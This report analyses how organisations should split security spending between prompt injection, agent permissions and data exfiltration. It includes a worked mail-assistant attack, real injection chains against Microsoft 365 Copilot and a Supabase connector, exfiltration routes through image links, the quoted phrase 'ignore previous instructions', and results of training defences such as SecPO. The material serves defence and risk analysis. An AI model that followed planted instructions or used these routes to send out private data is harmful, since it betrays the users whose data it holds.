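# Dividing security effort between prompt injection, permissions and data exfiltration in deployed AI systems

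## How injection, permissions and data exfiltration combine in one attack

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code shell, to carry out a task. The text an agent reads while working can change what it does next, a weakness that conventional software mostly lacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Security teams also worry about the agent's permissions, meaning the data, tools and accounts it can use whether or not the task needs them, and about data exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it.

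An organisation that deploys agents has to divide a limited security budget among prompt injection, permissions and data exfiltration. It cannot assess the three separately, because a typical data theft involves all of them. The injection takes over the agent, the permissions determine what the attacker can reach, and some outbound route carries the data away. Improving one defence therefore changes the benefit of improving the others.

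### One stream of text

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for a user by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks for a text file summarizing the mentions of some event in recent emails, and the model calls tools to search the mail, retrieve messages and write the file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may then fetch background documents from a database and reason about a plan. Next it writes a tool call, ordinary software executes the call, and the result is added to the model's working context for the next round.

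A conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, keeps them all in one memory, with the developer's instructions next to the web page it has just opened. The markers that separate these parts are also text, and the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models therefore enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, unlike databases, where programmers can prevent SQL injection.

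A model that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would avoid the attack but would be a poor agent, because some outside text should change what an agent does. Tool documentation is one example. Similarly, an agent summarising a bug report may rightly follow a pointer in it to a second report. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such instructions from injections by where they came from and how far they shift the task, but current agents cannot reliably establish the source.

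An attacker can deliver the text directly, by typing it to the agent, or indirectly, by planting it where the agent will read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and listed web pages, emails, code repositories and images among the possible carriers. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV, and a recruiter's screening model that follows it. Indirect injection is more serious for most organisations, because someone who plants text gets the access of whoever's agent reads it, while someone who types to an agent can usually do little more than their own account allows.

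Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two problems dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own users' data at risk.

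### A mail assistant under attack

In an invented example, Dana, a sales manager at a manufacturer, uses a mail assistant that can read and search her mailbox, delete messages and send mail in her name. Every morning she asks it to summarise her unread messages.

One morning the unread emails include a stranger's enquiry about delivery times. Below the enquiry, the sender has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, asking the assistant to find all messages about contract prices, forward them to an outside address and leave this email out of the summary. The assistant opens the email because Dana asked for unread mail, and the hidden paragraph enters the model's context alongside her request. At this point the threat is indirect prompt injection, and the available defences work on incoming text. A detector might flag the paragraph. The mail system might also withhold messages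 from unknown senders, but the summary would then miss real enquiries.

The model then treats the paragraph as part of its task. The injection has now hijacked the agent, which acts for the attacker. Training a model to prioritize the user's request over text in emails makes a hijack less likely. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, and Dana has lost nothing.

Next the assistant searches Dana's mailbox for contract prices and finds six years of them. This step exploits excessive permissions. Summarizing unread mail does not require searching the archive, but Dana's firm had granted that access because it was useful on other days. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The hijacked assistant could then have reached only that morning's unread messages, perhaps thirty emails.

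Finally, the assistant exfiltrates the prices by forwarding them to the attacker. A mail-server rule that restricts the assistant to addresses inside the company would block the message. Removing the send function, which the assistant didn't need to write a summary, would also block it. Because sending is a permission, removing it counts as work on both permissions and exfiltration. Data might still leave by other routes. Willison notes that a tool can pass stolen data to an attacker if it can make a web request, load an image or even offer the user a link to click.

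*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December 2026, describes three such chains in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's work emails, chats and files. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker's email sits unopened in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it in response to an ordinary request from the user. Data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers who found them know of no real attack that used them.

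Defences failed at more than one link. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the chains got past Microsoft's protections against injection, and AIAIAI.FYI adds that a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox also failed. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analysed an earlier attack on Copilot in which a single crafted email evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and then its removal of links. The ReLeak team says that "too little progress has been made" between the two attacks. The team belongs to Cato Networks, which sells AI security products, so it may be overstating the point somewhat, but the flaws were real and Microsoft patched them.

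Criminals have started sending emails of this kind too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual lure for the human reader.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Dana's problem is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name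 of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy thought the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and "had no way to keep them apart". He favoured capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. The program then has to specify which authority it is using for each action, so the compiler's own licence no longer authorises a user's request.

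Dana's assistant is in the compiler's position, acting with her authority on a stranger's instructions. Hardy's cure does not work well here, because it depends on the program tracking whose request it is serving at each moment, and a model reading one mixed stream of tokens cannot reliably do that. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused one can do. The article repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Dana's assistant should not be able to search her mailbox while it reads the stranger's email, because the stranger could not search it.

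An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Untrusted content lets the injection in, permissions expose the private data, and external communication is the route for exfiltration. A mail assistant that can read and send email meets all three conditions as soon as it is deployed.

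Other agents acquire this combination less visibly. Willison recounts a case in which the firm General Analysis examined a connector that gives coding assistants access to databases hosted by Supabase. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets. One of them, filed by an attacker, contains instructions to read a table of private access tokens and post the contents as a new message in the ticket. The assistant can read the table because its elevated access bypasses the rules that normally limit who may see which rows. The attacker then collects the tokens from the support thread. Read-only access would have prevented the assistant from writing the tokens to the database, but a firewall that looks for connections to unfamiliar websites would not have detected the write.

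Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to remove without ruining the agent's usefulness. The Chromium browser project has followed similar reasoning since 2019, allowing its code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta later applied the idea to agents in its Rule of Two.

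### The threats on their own

The trifecta covers data theft, but agents can also do harm when no data is stolen. Willison treats agents that accidentally delete the wrong files or clear a production database as a safety problem separate from injection. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes a folder of customer orders. No attacker took part and no data left the company, so neither an injection detector nor a list of allowed recipients would have helped. Only tighter permissions or a good backup would have.

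A hijack can also do its damage inside the organisation. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Each message contained an invisible instruction for any agent that might summarise it or act on it. If such a message led an agent with payment authority to pay the invoice, the firm would lose money without any data leaking. Greshake and colleagues listed further harms of this sort in 2023, including false summaries, injections that spread from one mailbox to the next, and attacks that make the assistant unusable.

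Most research on injection is about attacks on integrity, which mainly redirect what the model or agent does. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 were about attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. These numbers are a poor guide to what criminals do, because they count papers, several of which are about tampering with the scores of automated reviewers. Still, they show how much a defence against exfiltration leaves untouched. Lockdown Mode, for example, is a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, but OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

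Data can also leak without a hijack. For example, an assistant might confuse two customers named Martin and send one the other's price list. A list of approved recipients may not prevent this, because the recipient may be on it.

### Guardrails and architecture

The defences in Dana's story differ in what makes the decision. A guardrail lowers the chance of a bad outcome by assessing content or behaviour, as an injection detector does. Architecture is the design that determines which data and actions can be combined, whatever the model does. Architectures rely heavily on deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces without relying on a model's judgement, though an organisation can add a single rule of this kind to an existing agent. Usage varies, and Christodorescu and colleagues, for instance, also apply "guardrail" to deterministic mechanisms.

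| Defence for the mail assistant | Link it acts on | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model to rank Dana's request above text in emails | Hijack | Guardrail |
| A detector that scans incoming mail for injections | Injection | Guardrail |
| A classifier that examines each tool call before it runs | Search and sending | Guardrail |
| Access to today's unread mail only | Search | Deterministic control |
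| A list of allowed recipients | Sending | Deterministic control |
| One model that reads strangers' mail and has no tools, and another that has tools and never sees that mail | Hijack, search and sending | Architecture |
| Dana's approval for each outgoing message | Sending | Mixed: software enforces the pause, a person judges |

The case for deterministic controls is that guardrails stop attacks only some of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what a processor's memory protection would be worth if it worked only with some probability. If a check refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% it lets through. Willison rejects products that advertise a 95% catch rate for the same reason. Guardrails have improved a good deal since he made that objection. In a July 2026 test for Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models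 in Claude Code, a coding agent, with a guardrail called auto mode running. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation.

Deterministic controls also fail, usually because the rule is too loose. Salesforce had restricted Agentforce to loading images from a list of approved domains, which should have stopped an injected instruction from sending customer data out in an image address. But one domain on the list had expired. Researchers registered it, and the leaked records appeared in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the links its agent could generate.

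## How to compare the value of different defences

A defence is worth the loss it prevents minus what it costs. To estimate that loss, a security team can follow an attack along one path, such as incoming email, and multiply five numbers:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of a hijack × chance that the agent's permissions reach something valuable × chance that the harm completes × loss when it does

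Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana's mail assistant receives 20 emails containing prompt injections a year. One in twenty hijacks the assistant, valuable data is within reach in half of the hijacks, the attacker gets the data out in 40% of those cases, and each theft costs $500,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $500,000, or $100,000 a year.

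The loss is the product of these numbers, so halving any one of them halves the loss. A detector that lowers the hijack rate from 5% to 2.5% saves $50,000, and so does a recipient list that lowers the completion rate from 40% to 20%. The saving depends on the proportional reduction, so a cut from 5% to 1% is worth more than a cut from 50% to 25%, even though it is fewer percentage points.

Defences on the same path are therefore best compared by their cost for a given proportional reduction, such as cost per halving. If the detector costs $10,000 a year, it costs $10,000 per halving. A mail gateway that costs $25,000 and stops 90% of thefts achieves about 3.3 halvings at roughly $7,500 each, so it is better value despite its higher total cost. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks to expect, because the number of attempts is the same for both defences.

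The formula can overstate the value of a defence in two ways. A filter that removes mostly crude injections leaves the skilled ones, which are more likely to succeed at the later steps, so the loss falls by less than the hijack rate does. The error is bigger with persistent attackers, because the formula counts every success as a new loss, but an attacker who wants one particular secret needs to succeed only once. With the numbers above, each attempt has a 1% chance of ending in theft. Over 20 attempts, halving that chance also nearly halves the probability of at least one theft, from about 18% to 9.5%. Over 1,000 attempts, it lowers the probability only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. Against someone who can keep trying, halving a guardrail's failure rate reduces the risk very little unless that rate is already low.

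### Several paths and several layers

Most agents read more than email. Suppose Dana's assistant also opens web pages and shared documents, and that the expected yearly losses are $100,000 from attacks through email, $60,000 through web pages and $40,000 through shared documents. The firm is considering a detector that stops 80% of attacks arriving by email, and a rule on outgoing traffic that stops 60% of thefts wherever the injection came from.

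| Defence | Saving on email | Saving on web pages | Saving on documents | Total saving if bought alone | Extra saving if the other is already in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail detector | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| Outbound rule | $60,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 | $72,000 |

The outbound rule is less effective than the detector on email, but it saves more overall because it covers every path. Once it is running, only $40,000 of loss remains on email, and the detector can save 80% of that, or $32,000. At a price of $50,000, the detector would be worth buying for an undefended assistant but not for one that already has the outbound rule. A vendor's figure for how much a product saves is of little use unless you know which defences the buyer already has.

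This arithmetic also assumes that the two defences fail independently. If two detectors each miss 10% of injections, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same 10% as the first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the related problem of averaging the signals of N monitors built on the same underlying model. When the monitors' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 − r)/N + r times that of a single monitor. With a correlation of 0.4, ten monitors reduce the variance to 46% of a single monitor's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 40%.

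Sometimes an additional defence prevents more loss than the one before. If stolen data can leave through an image address or a link, blocking images alone may prevent almost no loss, because the attacker uses the link. Blocking the link as well then prevents nearly all the loss. It would make sense to treat closing all three ReLeak routes out of Copilot as a single defence when estimating its value.

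### How much to spend in total

Cost per halving tells a firm what to buy first, but not when to stop. The standard answer comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They consider a firm with vulnerability v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack comes at all, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), which they call the security breach function. The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

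[v − S(z, v)]L − z

At the best level of spending, one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the first-order condition, which in symbols is −S′(z, v)L = 1, where S′ is the slope of the breach function as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb work with two families of breach function:

S = v/(az + 1)^b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 1

S = v^(az + 1), with a > 0

In both families the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

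The second family shows where 1/e comes from. It equals v·e^(−kz), where k = a·ln(1/v), so every halving of the risk costs the same amount. The first-order condition gives z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, spending is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, which reaches its maximum of 1/e at x = e.

Suppose Dana's firm expects to lose $100,000 a year on email, and each $10,000 it spends on protection halves the remaining expected loss. It should spend about $28,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $14,400. If each halving cost $25,500, it should spend the maximum of 37% of its original expected loss. Above about $69,000 per halving, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar. The share therefore rises and then falls as protection gets more expensive, and most firms in the model spend less than 37%.

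The result assumes that the firm cares only about average losses and makes one decision for one period. It also assumes that the firm can buy any amount of security, that each extra dollar adds less protection than the last, and that attackers neither give up nor try harder when defences improve.

The 37% limit does not hold for every firm that meets these assumptions. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson constructed a breach function that satisfies Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but for which optimal spending can reach 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, he found cases where it came arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken's *Returns to Information Security Investment* (2006) gives further exceptions, including an S-shaped function in which spending has little effect until it reaches a higher level.

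The ceiling holds whenever each further halving of the loss costs at least as much as the one before. Detectors and training probably come close to meeting this condition, because they stop the easy attacks first. A redesign often doesn't meet it. If separating the model that reads strangers' mail from the model that can send mail costs $80,000 a year, does nothing until it is complete, and then removes almost all of a $100,000 loss, the firm should spend the $80,000.

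*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb model to investment in "action control" for agents, meaning rules enforced at the moment of action on what an agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. It keeps the model's ceiling on investment of about 37% of expected loss. Much of action control is all-or-nothing engineering, for which the ceiling does not hold, so the figure seems more useful as a check on spending that a firm can adjust gradually, such as monitoring, than as a limit on rebuilding an agent.

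### Why access differs from yearly spending

Gordon and Loeb take the firm's exposure as given, but a firm that deploys agents chooses how widely to use them. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds this choice into a model where the firm picks its level of AI deployment, α, together with its yearly security spending, d. Its profit is:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

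Here θ is the capability of the AI and μ is how ready the firm is to use it, so the first term is the value of deployment. The second is the rising cost of reorganising work around AI. The third is the expected security loss, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. The parameter λ measures how severe a breach is, given the firm's access controls, data segmentation and containment.

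Capability appears in the damage term because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more data and authority, and that their controls haven't caught up. Choi cites some evidence for this, a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed. But no dataset records how an agent's authority varies with its capability, and Choi presents the link as a condition for the model to apply rather than a general law.

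For a given level of deployment, the best security spending is

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1) when λθ is greater than 1, and zero otherwise.

The table gives the results per unit of deployment.

| λθ | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 |

A breach chance of 1 means that the extra exposure created by AI has no defence of its own, not that the whole firm is certain to be breached.

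Choi's breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with b = 1. For this function, optimal spending is at most 25% of the undefended loss, which is lower than the 37% limit. It reaches 25% at λθ = 4 and is 22% at λθ = 9. Two reasonable-looking breach functions give quite different limits, which is a reason not to treat either percentage as precise.

The distinction between λ and d is the most useful part of the model for dividing a budget. Yearly spending (d) pays for monitoring, detection and incident response, which make a breach less likely only while the firm keeps paying. Access boundaries and segmentation, which determine λ, limit what any breach can do. They build up over years, so Choi treats λ as fixed within the period. Firms can lower λ over time, but each further reduction is more expensive, so a firm may rationally leave some excess access in place.

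Choi scales λ to IBM's 2024 breach costs, setting the global average of $4.88 million to 1, which puts health care, at $9.77 million, at 2. With θ and μ both at 2, a health-care firm would deploy one unit of AI, spend one unit on security and make a profit of 0.5. If better access controls brought its λ down to 1, the firm would deploy about 2.2 units, spend 0.9 on security and make a profit of 2.4. The chance of a breach would rise from 50% to 71%, because each breach would do less damage and the firm would spend less per unit of AI on preventing one. A security team that judged itself by the number of incidents would therefore count the better controls as a failure, even though they raised the firm's profit.

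The model also predicts that a firm may deploy less AI as the AI gets more capable, if λ exceeds both 1 and θ. In Choi's illustrative numbers for health care, the best level of deployment falls from 1.5 to 1 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. The effect disappears if a firm can adopt more capable AI without giving it more access, so the prediction applies to firms with weak controls.

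Lowering λ usually takes staff time, and it can prevent an agent from completing an unusual task because it no longer has the access it needs. Choi's profit function leaves out this lost work. The gain from 0.5 to 2.4 is therefore the most the firm could afford to pay for the change, before subtracting the value of that work.

### When attackers respond

So far the number of attempts has been fixed, and attackers have not changed their methods. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, drop the second assumption. They ask how a defender should divide a budget B between detection and prevention. Detection means monitoring and responding, and prevention means removing a dangerous ability beforehand, for example by withholding payment authority from an agent. If D is the amount spent on detection, the total risk is:

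risk = H·e^(−D) + C(1 + kD)·e^(−2(B − D))

H is the amount of harm that a defender can still catch and reverse, and C is the attacker's capability to cause irreversible harm. Detection reduces only the first term, while prevention reduces only the second. Prevention works at twice the rate because removing an ability both blocks the attack and leaves the attacker less to gain. The factor 1 + kD represents deflection, which means that attackers put more effort into harm that nobody can catch in time as the defender spends more on detection.

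Nagaraj and Lee prove that the whole budget should go to prevention once the attacker's capability, C, reaches H·e^(2B)/(2 + k). Below that threshold, some of the budget should go to detection. In their example, B, H and k are all 1, so the threshold is 2.46. When C is 1.5 times the threshold, spending everything on prevention gives a risk of 1.50, while splitting the budget evenly between prevention and detection gives 2.65.

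The theorem follows from the formula, but most of its conclusion is built into the formula's assumptions. Removing deflection by setting k to zero raises the threshold only from 2.46 to 3.69, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm. The threshold is also very sensitive to the budget, B. Doubling B raises it to 18.2, so a well-funded defender should keep paying for detection against all but the most capable attackers.

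In their separate illustration of deflection, raising detection spending from 0 to 4 increases the harm through the undetectable channel from 0.15 to 0.40. But by the same equations, it reduces the attacker's total return over both channels from about 1.08 to 0.40. Detection has therefore backfired only if a unit of irreversible harm is much worse than a unit of the other kind.

For agents, it matters a lot whether a defence detects or prevents harm. Nobody can recall data once a stranger has a copy, so an alert that arrives after the email has gone counts as detection, while a list of allowed recipients counts as prevention. An injection filter fits neither category well, because it judges content, like a monitor, but acts before any harm happens. The theorem doesn't specify how much to spend on such a filter.

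*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) also lets the number of attacks respond to the defences. In a Stackelberg model, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The defender first pays for a rate m of finding vulnerabilities through testing and a rate u of repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into finding a vulnerability before the defender does. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the exploit works, pays c for each unit of effort, and finds vulnerabilities at rate r per unit of effort.

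The attacker's best choice is to make no effort at all when

m × u ≥ vr/c

Below that level, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mu ÷ (vr/c)). In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, vr/c is 4 and both defensive rates start at 1, so half of the opportunities end in compromise. Doubling one rate lowers this to 29%, and doubling both lowers it to zero because the attacker no longer gains anything by attacking.

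This makes the number of attempts in the five-number formula depend on the other factors, so a control that makes success less profitable can prevent more loss than its direct effect suggests. When the defender gets better at testing, an attacker may at first work harder to keep up, but even then the chance of compromise doesn't rise.

Full deterrence may still cost more than it saves. If the defender's loss is 8 per unit of time, full deterrence is worth buying only if an extra unit of the discovery rate costs at most 1 or an extra unit of the repair rate costs at most 0.25. At prices of 1.5 and 2, the best plan is to buy a little of both, which still lets a third of the opportunities end in compromise. In one example where attacks are very cheap, the best plan is to spend only on faster repair. The defender's total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 under a plan that can buy only discovery.

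That preference for repair makes sense only if the attacker profits gradually, for example by using a hijacked agent for weeks. Dana's price list is stolen within seconds, and a repair the next morning protects only what the attacker hasn't yet taken. A single firm is also unlikely to deter criminals who send the same email to thousands of companies, because writing it takes about the same effort whether or not that firm is a target. The model fits a targeted attack on a valuable organisation better.

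### How well each number is known

Of the five numbers, a firm can find out most about its own permissions. It can list which mailboxes, files and accounts each agent can open, test which of them a hijacked agent could reach, and test its outbound routes in the same way. Researchers have measured hijack rates many times, but the results vary widely with the model and the attacker's persistence. Loss figures such as IBM's $4.88 million cover data breaches of every kind. A single stolen price list may cost far less than that, or more if a competitor gets it at the right moment.

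Past incidents are a poor guide to the largest losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that more data would not change this, because most recorded attacks come from criminals seeking profit, while the worst outcomes come from attackers who want to cause damage and strike rarely.

The least certain number is how often attackers try prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest published count for the open web. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 100,000 random pages in a year would on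 average meet fewer than one such page.

Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 of these injections after adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, but only 13 were attempts to steal data. Nine of those were attempts to get the model's system prompt and four were attempts to get secrets. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it output nonsense, and 157 of those contained commands, such as one to delete a database. Thousands of others were placed defensively by people who wanted to keep their personal information or writing out of AI systems or to catch bots filling in forms.

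The count of 13 is probably too low, because a keyword search misses injections with unusual wording, and careful attackers have good reason to avoid stock phrases. The count is also weak evidence about targeted attacks, because someone who wants Dana's prices will email her directly, and web archives don't include her inbox.

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive gave Google two to three billion pages a month, and the study covered static sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. Google had to discard many research papers and security articles that only quoted injections. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that a small number of the real injections tried to exfiltrate data, including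 one that asked for the computer's password file by email. Google saw few advanced attacks and concluded that criminals had "yet not productionized this research at scale". The two studies agree, but both used the same archive and would miss any attacks it doesn't contain.

Email is the more relevant channel for an assistant like Dana's, but the evidence there is thinner. Sublime Security, which later found the fake-invoice campaign, estimates that such attacks make up less than 1% of the traffic it sees, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*. Sublime's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) adds that almost all the injections the firm had been seeing were meant to trick AI security tools into passing a malicious message as harmless. These attacks target the spam filter, and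 the final victim is still a person who clicks on a link.

IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* quotes a practitioner who had counted "a few dozen" unique phishing emails with hidden text in one week but had not seen the trick work. In some of them, the hidden text contained no instructions, only a newsletter or an entire romance novel in tiny type to make the message look harmless. Both Sublime and the practitioner describe only the mail their own systems caught, so neither figure is a rate for companies in general.

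With the invented numbers from the start of the section, each attempt on the mail path at Dana's firm carries an expected loss of $5,000. A $30,000 control that halves the loss saves $2,500 per attempt, so it pays for itself at 12 attempts a year. If the assistant reads 20,000 outside emails a year and Sublime's ceiling applies to them, up to 200 could contain an injection. Most of those would target a spam filter, and anywhere from zero to a few dozen could target an assistant. To find out whether it gets more than 12 a year, the firm would learn more from logging the injections in its own mail for a few months than from any published scan.

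## Training and filters that make injection less likely to succeed

The chance that an injection hijacks an agent depends on the model and the software around it. Developers can label text from outsiders, train the model to ignore instructions in it, scan it for injections and check the agent's actions before they run. These guardrails improved quickly during 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, describes a browser test in which attackers hijacked the previous model, Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts and Opus 5 in 3.7%.

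### Marking untrusted text

An agent receives messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool". The simplest guardrail gives untrusted text its own role, which *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls "input". Dana's request for a summary would go into a user message, and the stranger's email would go into an input message.

If the software that joins the messages into one sequence is well written, text inside one message cannot end that message and start another. An attacker can still write text that looks like the start of a new user message, and the model may treat it as real.

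Labelling also requires someone to know which text is untrusted. This is easy for an email from a stranger but harder when Dana pastes a paragraph from a website into her own request. Chen and colleagues assume the labels are correct, so their results don't apply to an agent that has to work out which text to trust.

Developers can also repeat the user's request after each tool result, so that the model reads it last. This adds very little overhead, and Chen and colleagues keep it on in their tests with AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of agent tasks with injections.

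### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Labels help only if the model has learned to follow them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy, a ranking that OpenAI teaches its models. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool responses. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

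SecAlign, a 2025 method from some of the SecPO team, and its successor Meta-SecAlign train models to behave similarly, using pairs of responses. To make each training example, the researchers take an ordinary task with an instruction and some data, then copy an instruction from another task into the data. The good response is what the original model would have written without the injection, and the bad response follows the injected instruction. Training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one.

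Meta-SecAlign does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for learning from pairs of responses. Let A measure how strongly the model in training prefers the good response when the injection is present. It is the natural logarithm of the good response's probability divided by the bad response's probability. R is the same quantity for the original, undefended model. Training tries to minimise this loss:

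loss = log(1 + e^(−β(A − R)))

The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a given difference between A and R matters. Comparing the model with its original version is meant to stop the model from drifting so far that it becomes less useful.

Meta-SecAlign measures R with the injection present. The original model tends to follow the injection, so R is often strongly negative, and the new model gets a low loss just for improving on a very bad starting point. SecPO measures R with the injection removed, because a perfectly defended model would behave as though the injection weren't there, and the original model's response to the clean text shows what that behaviour looks like.

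Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has reached 20, and that R is −40 with the injection and 30 without it. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−6)), or about 0.0025, so DPO has almost nothing left to correct. The SecPO loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.3. Both losses push the model in the same direction, but SecPO pushes almost 300 times as hard. SecPO therefore concentrates on the examples where the injection had the most effect on the original model.

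Chen and colleagues also train on stronger attacks. An attacking model proposes eight injections, a judging model scores how well each one works, and the best goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found. They ran this search while training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then reused the resulting injections to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. The results for the larger model were:

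| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks: success rate | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per task: success rate | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, 1,838 cases with fixed strong attacks: success rate | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, no attack: tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

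Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well as SecPO against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. But it was only slightly better than no defence against the strong fixed attacks in DTaP-Bench, or on AgentDojo when the attacker could refine its injections against the model. SecPO's two changes, training on stronger attacks and using a new loss, both contributed to the improvement. On a separate test of instruction-following, training on stronger attacks lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it further to 13.3%.

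The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo also rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That excludes the cost of failed searches, but it would hardly deter an attacker seeking a price list worth $500,000.

Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 attacks from DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the task correctly, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

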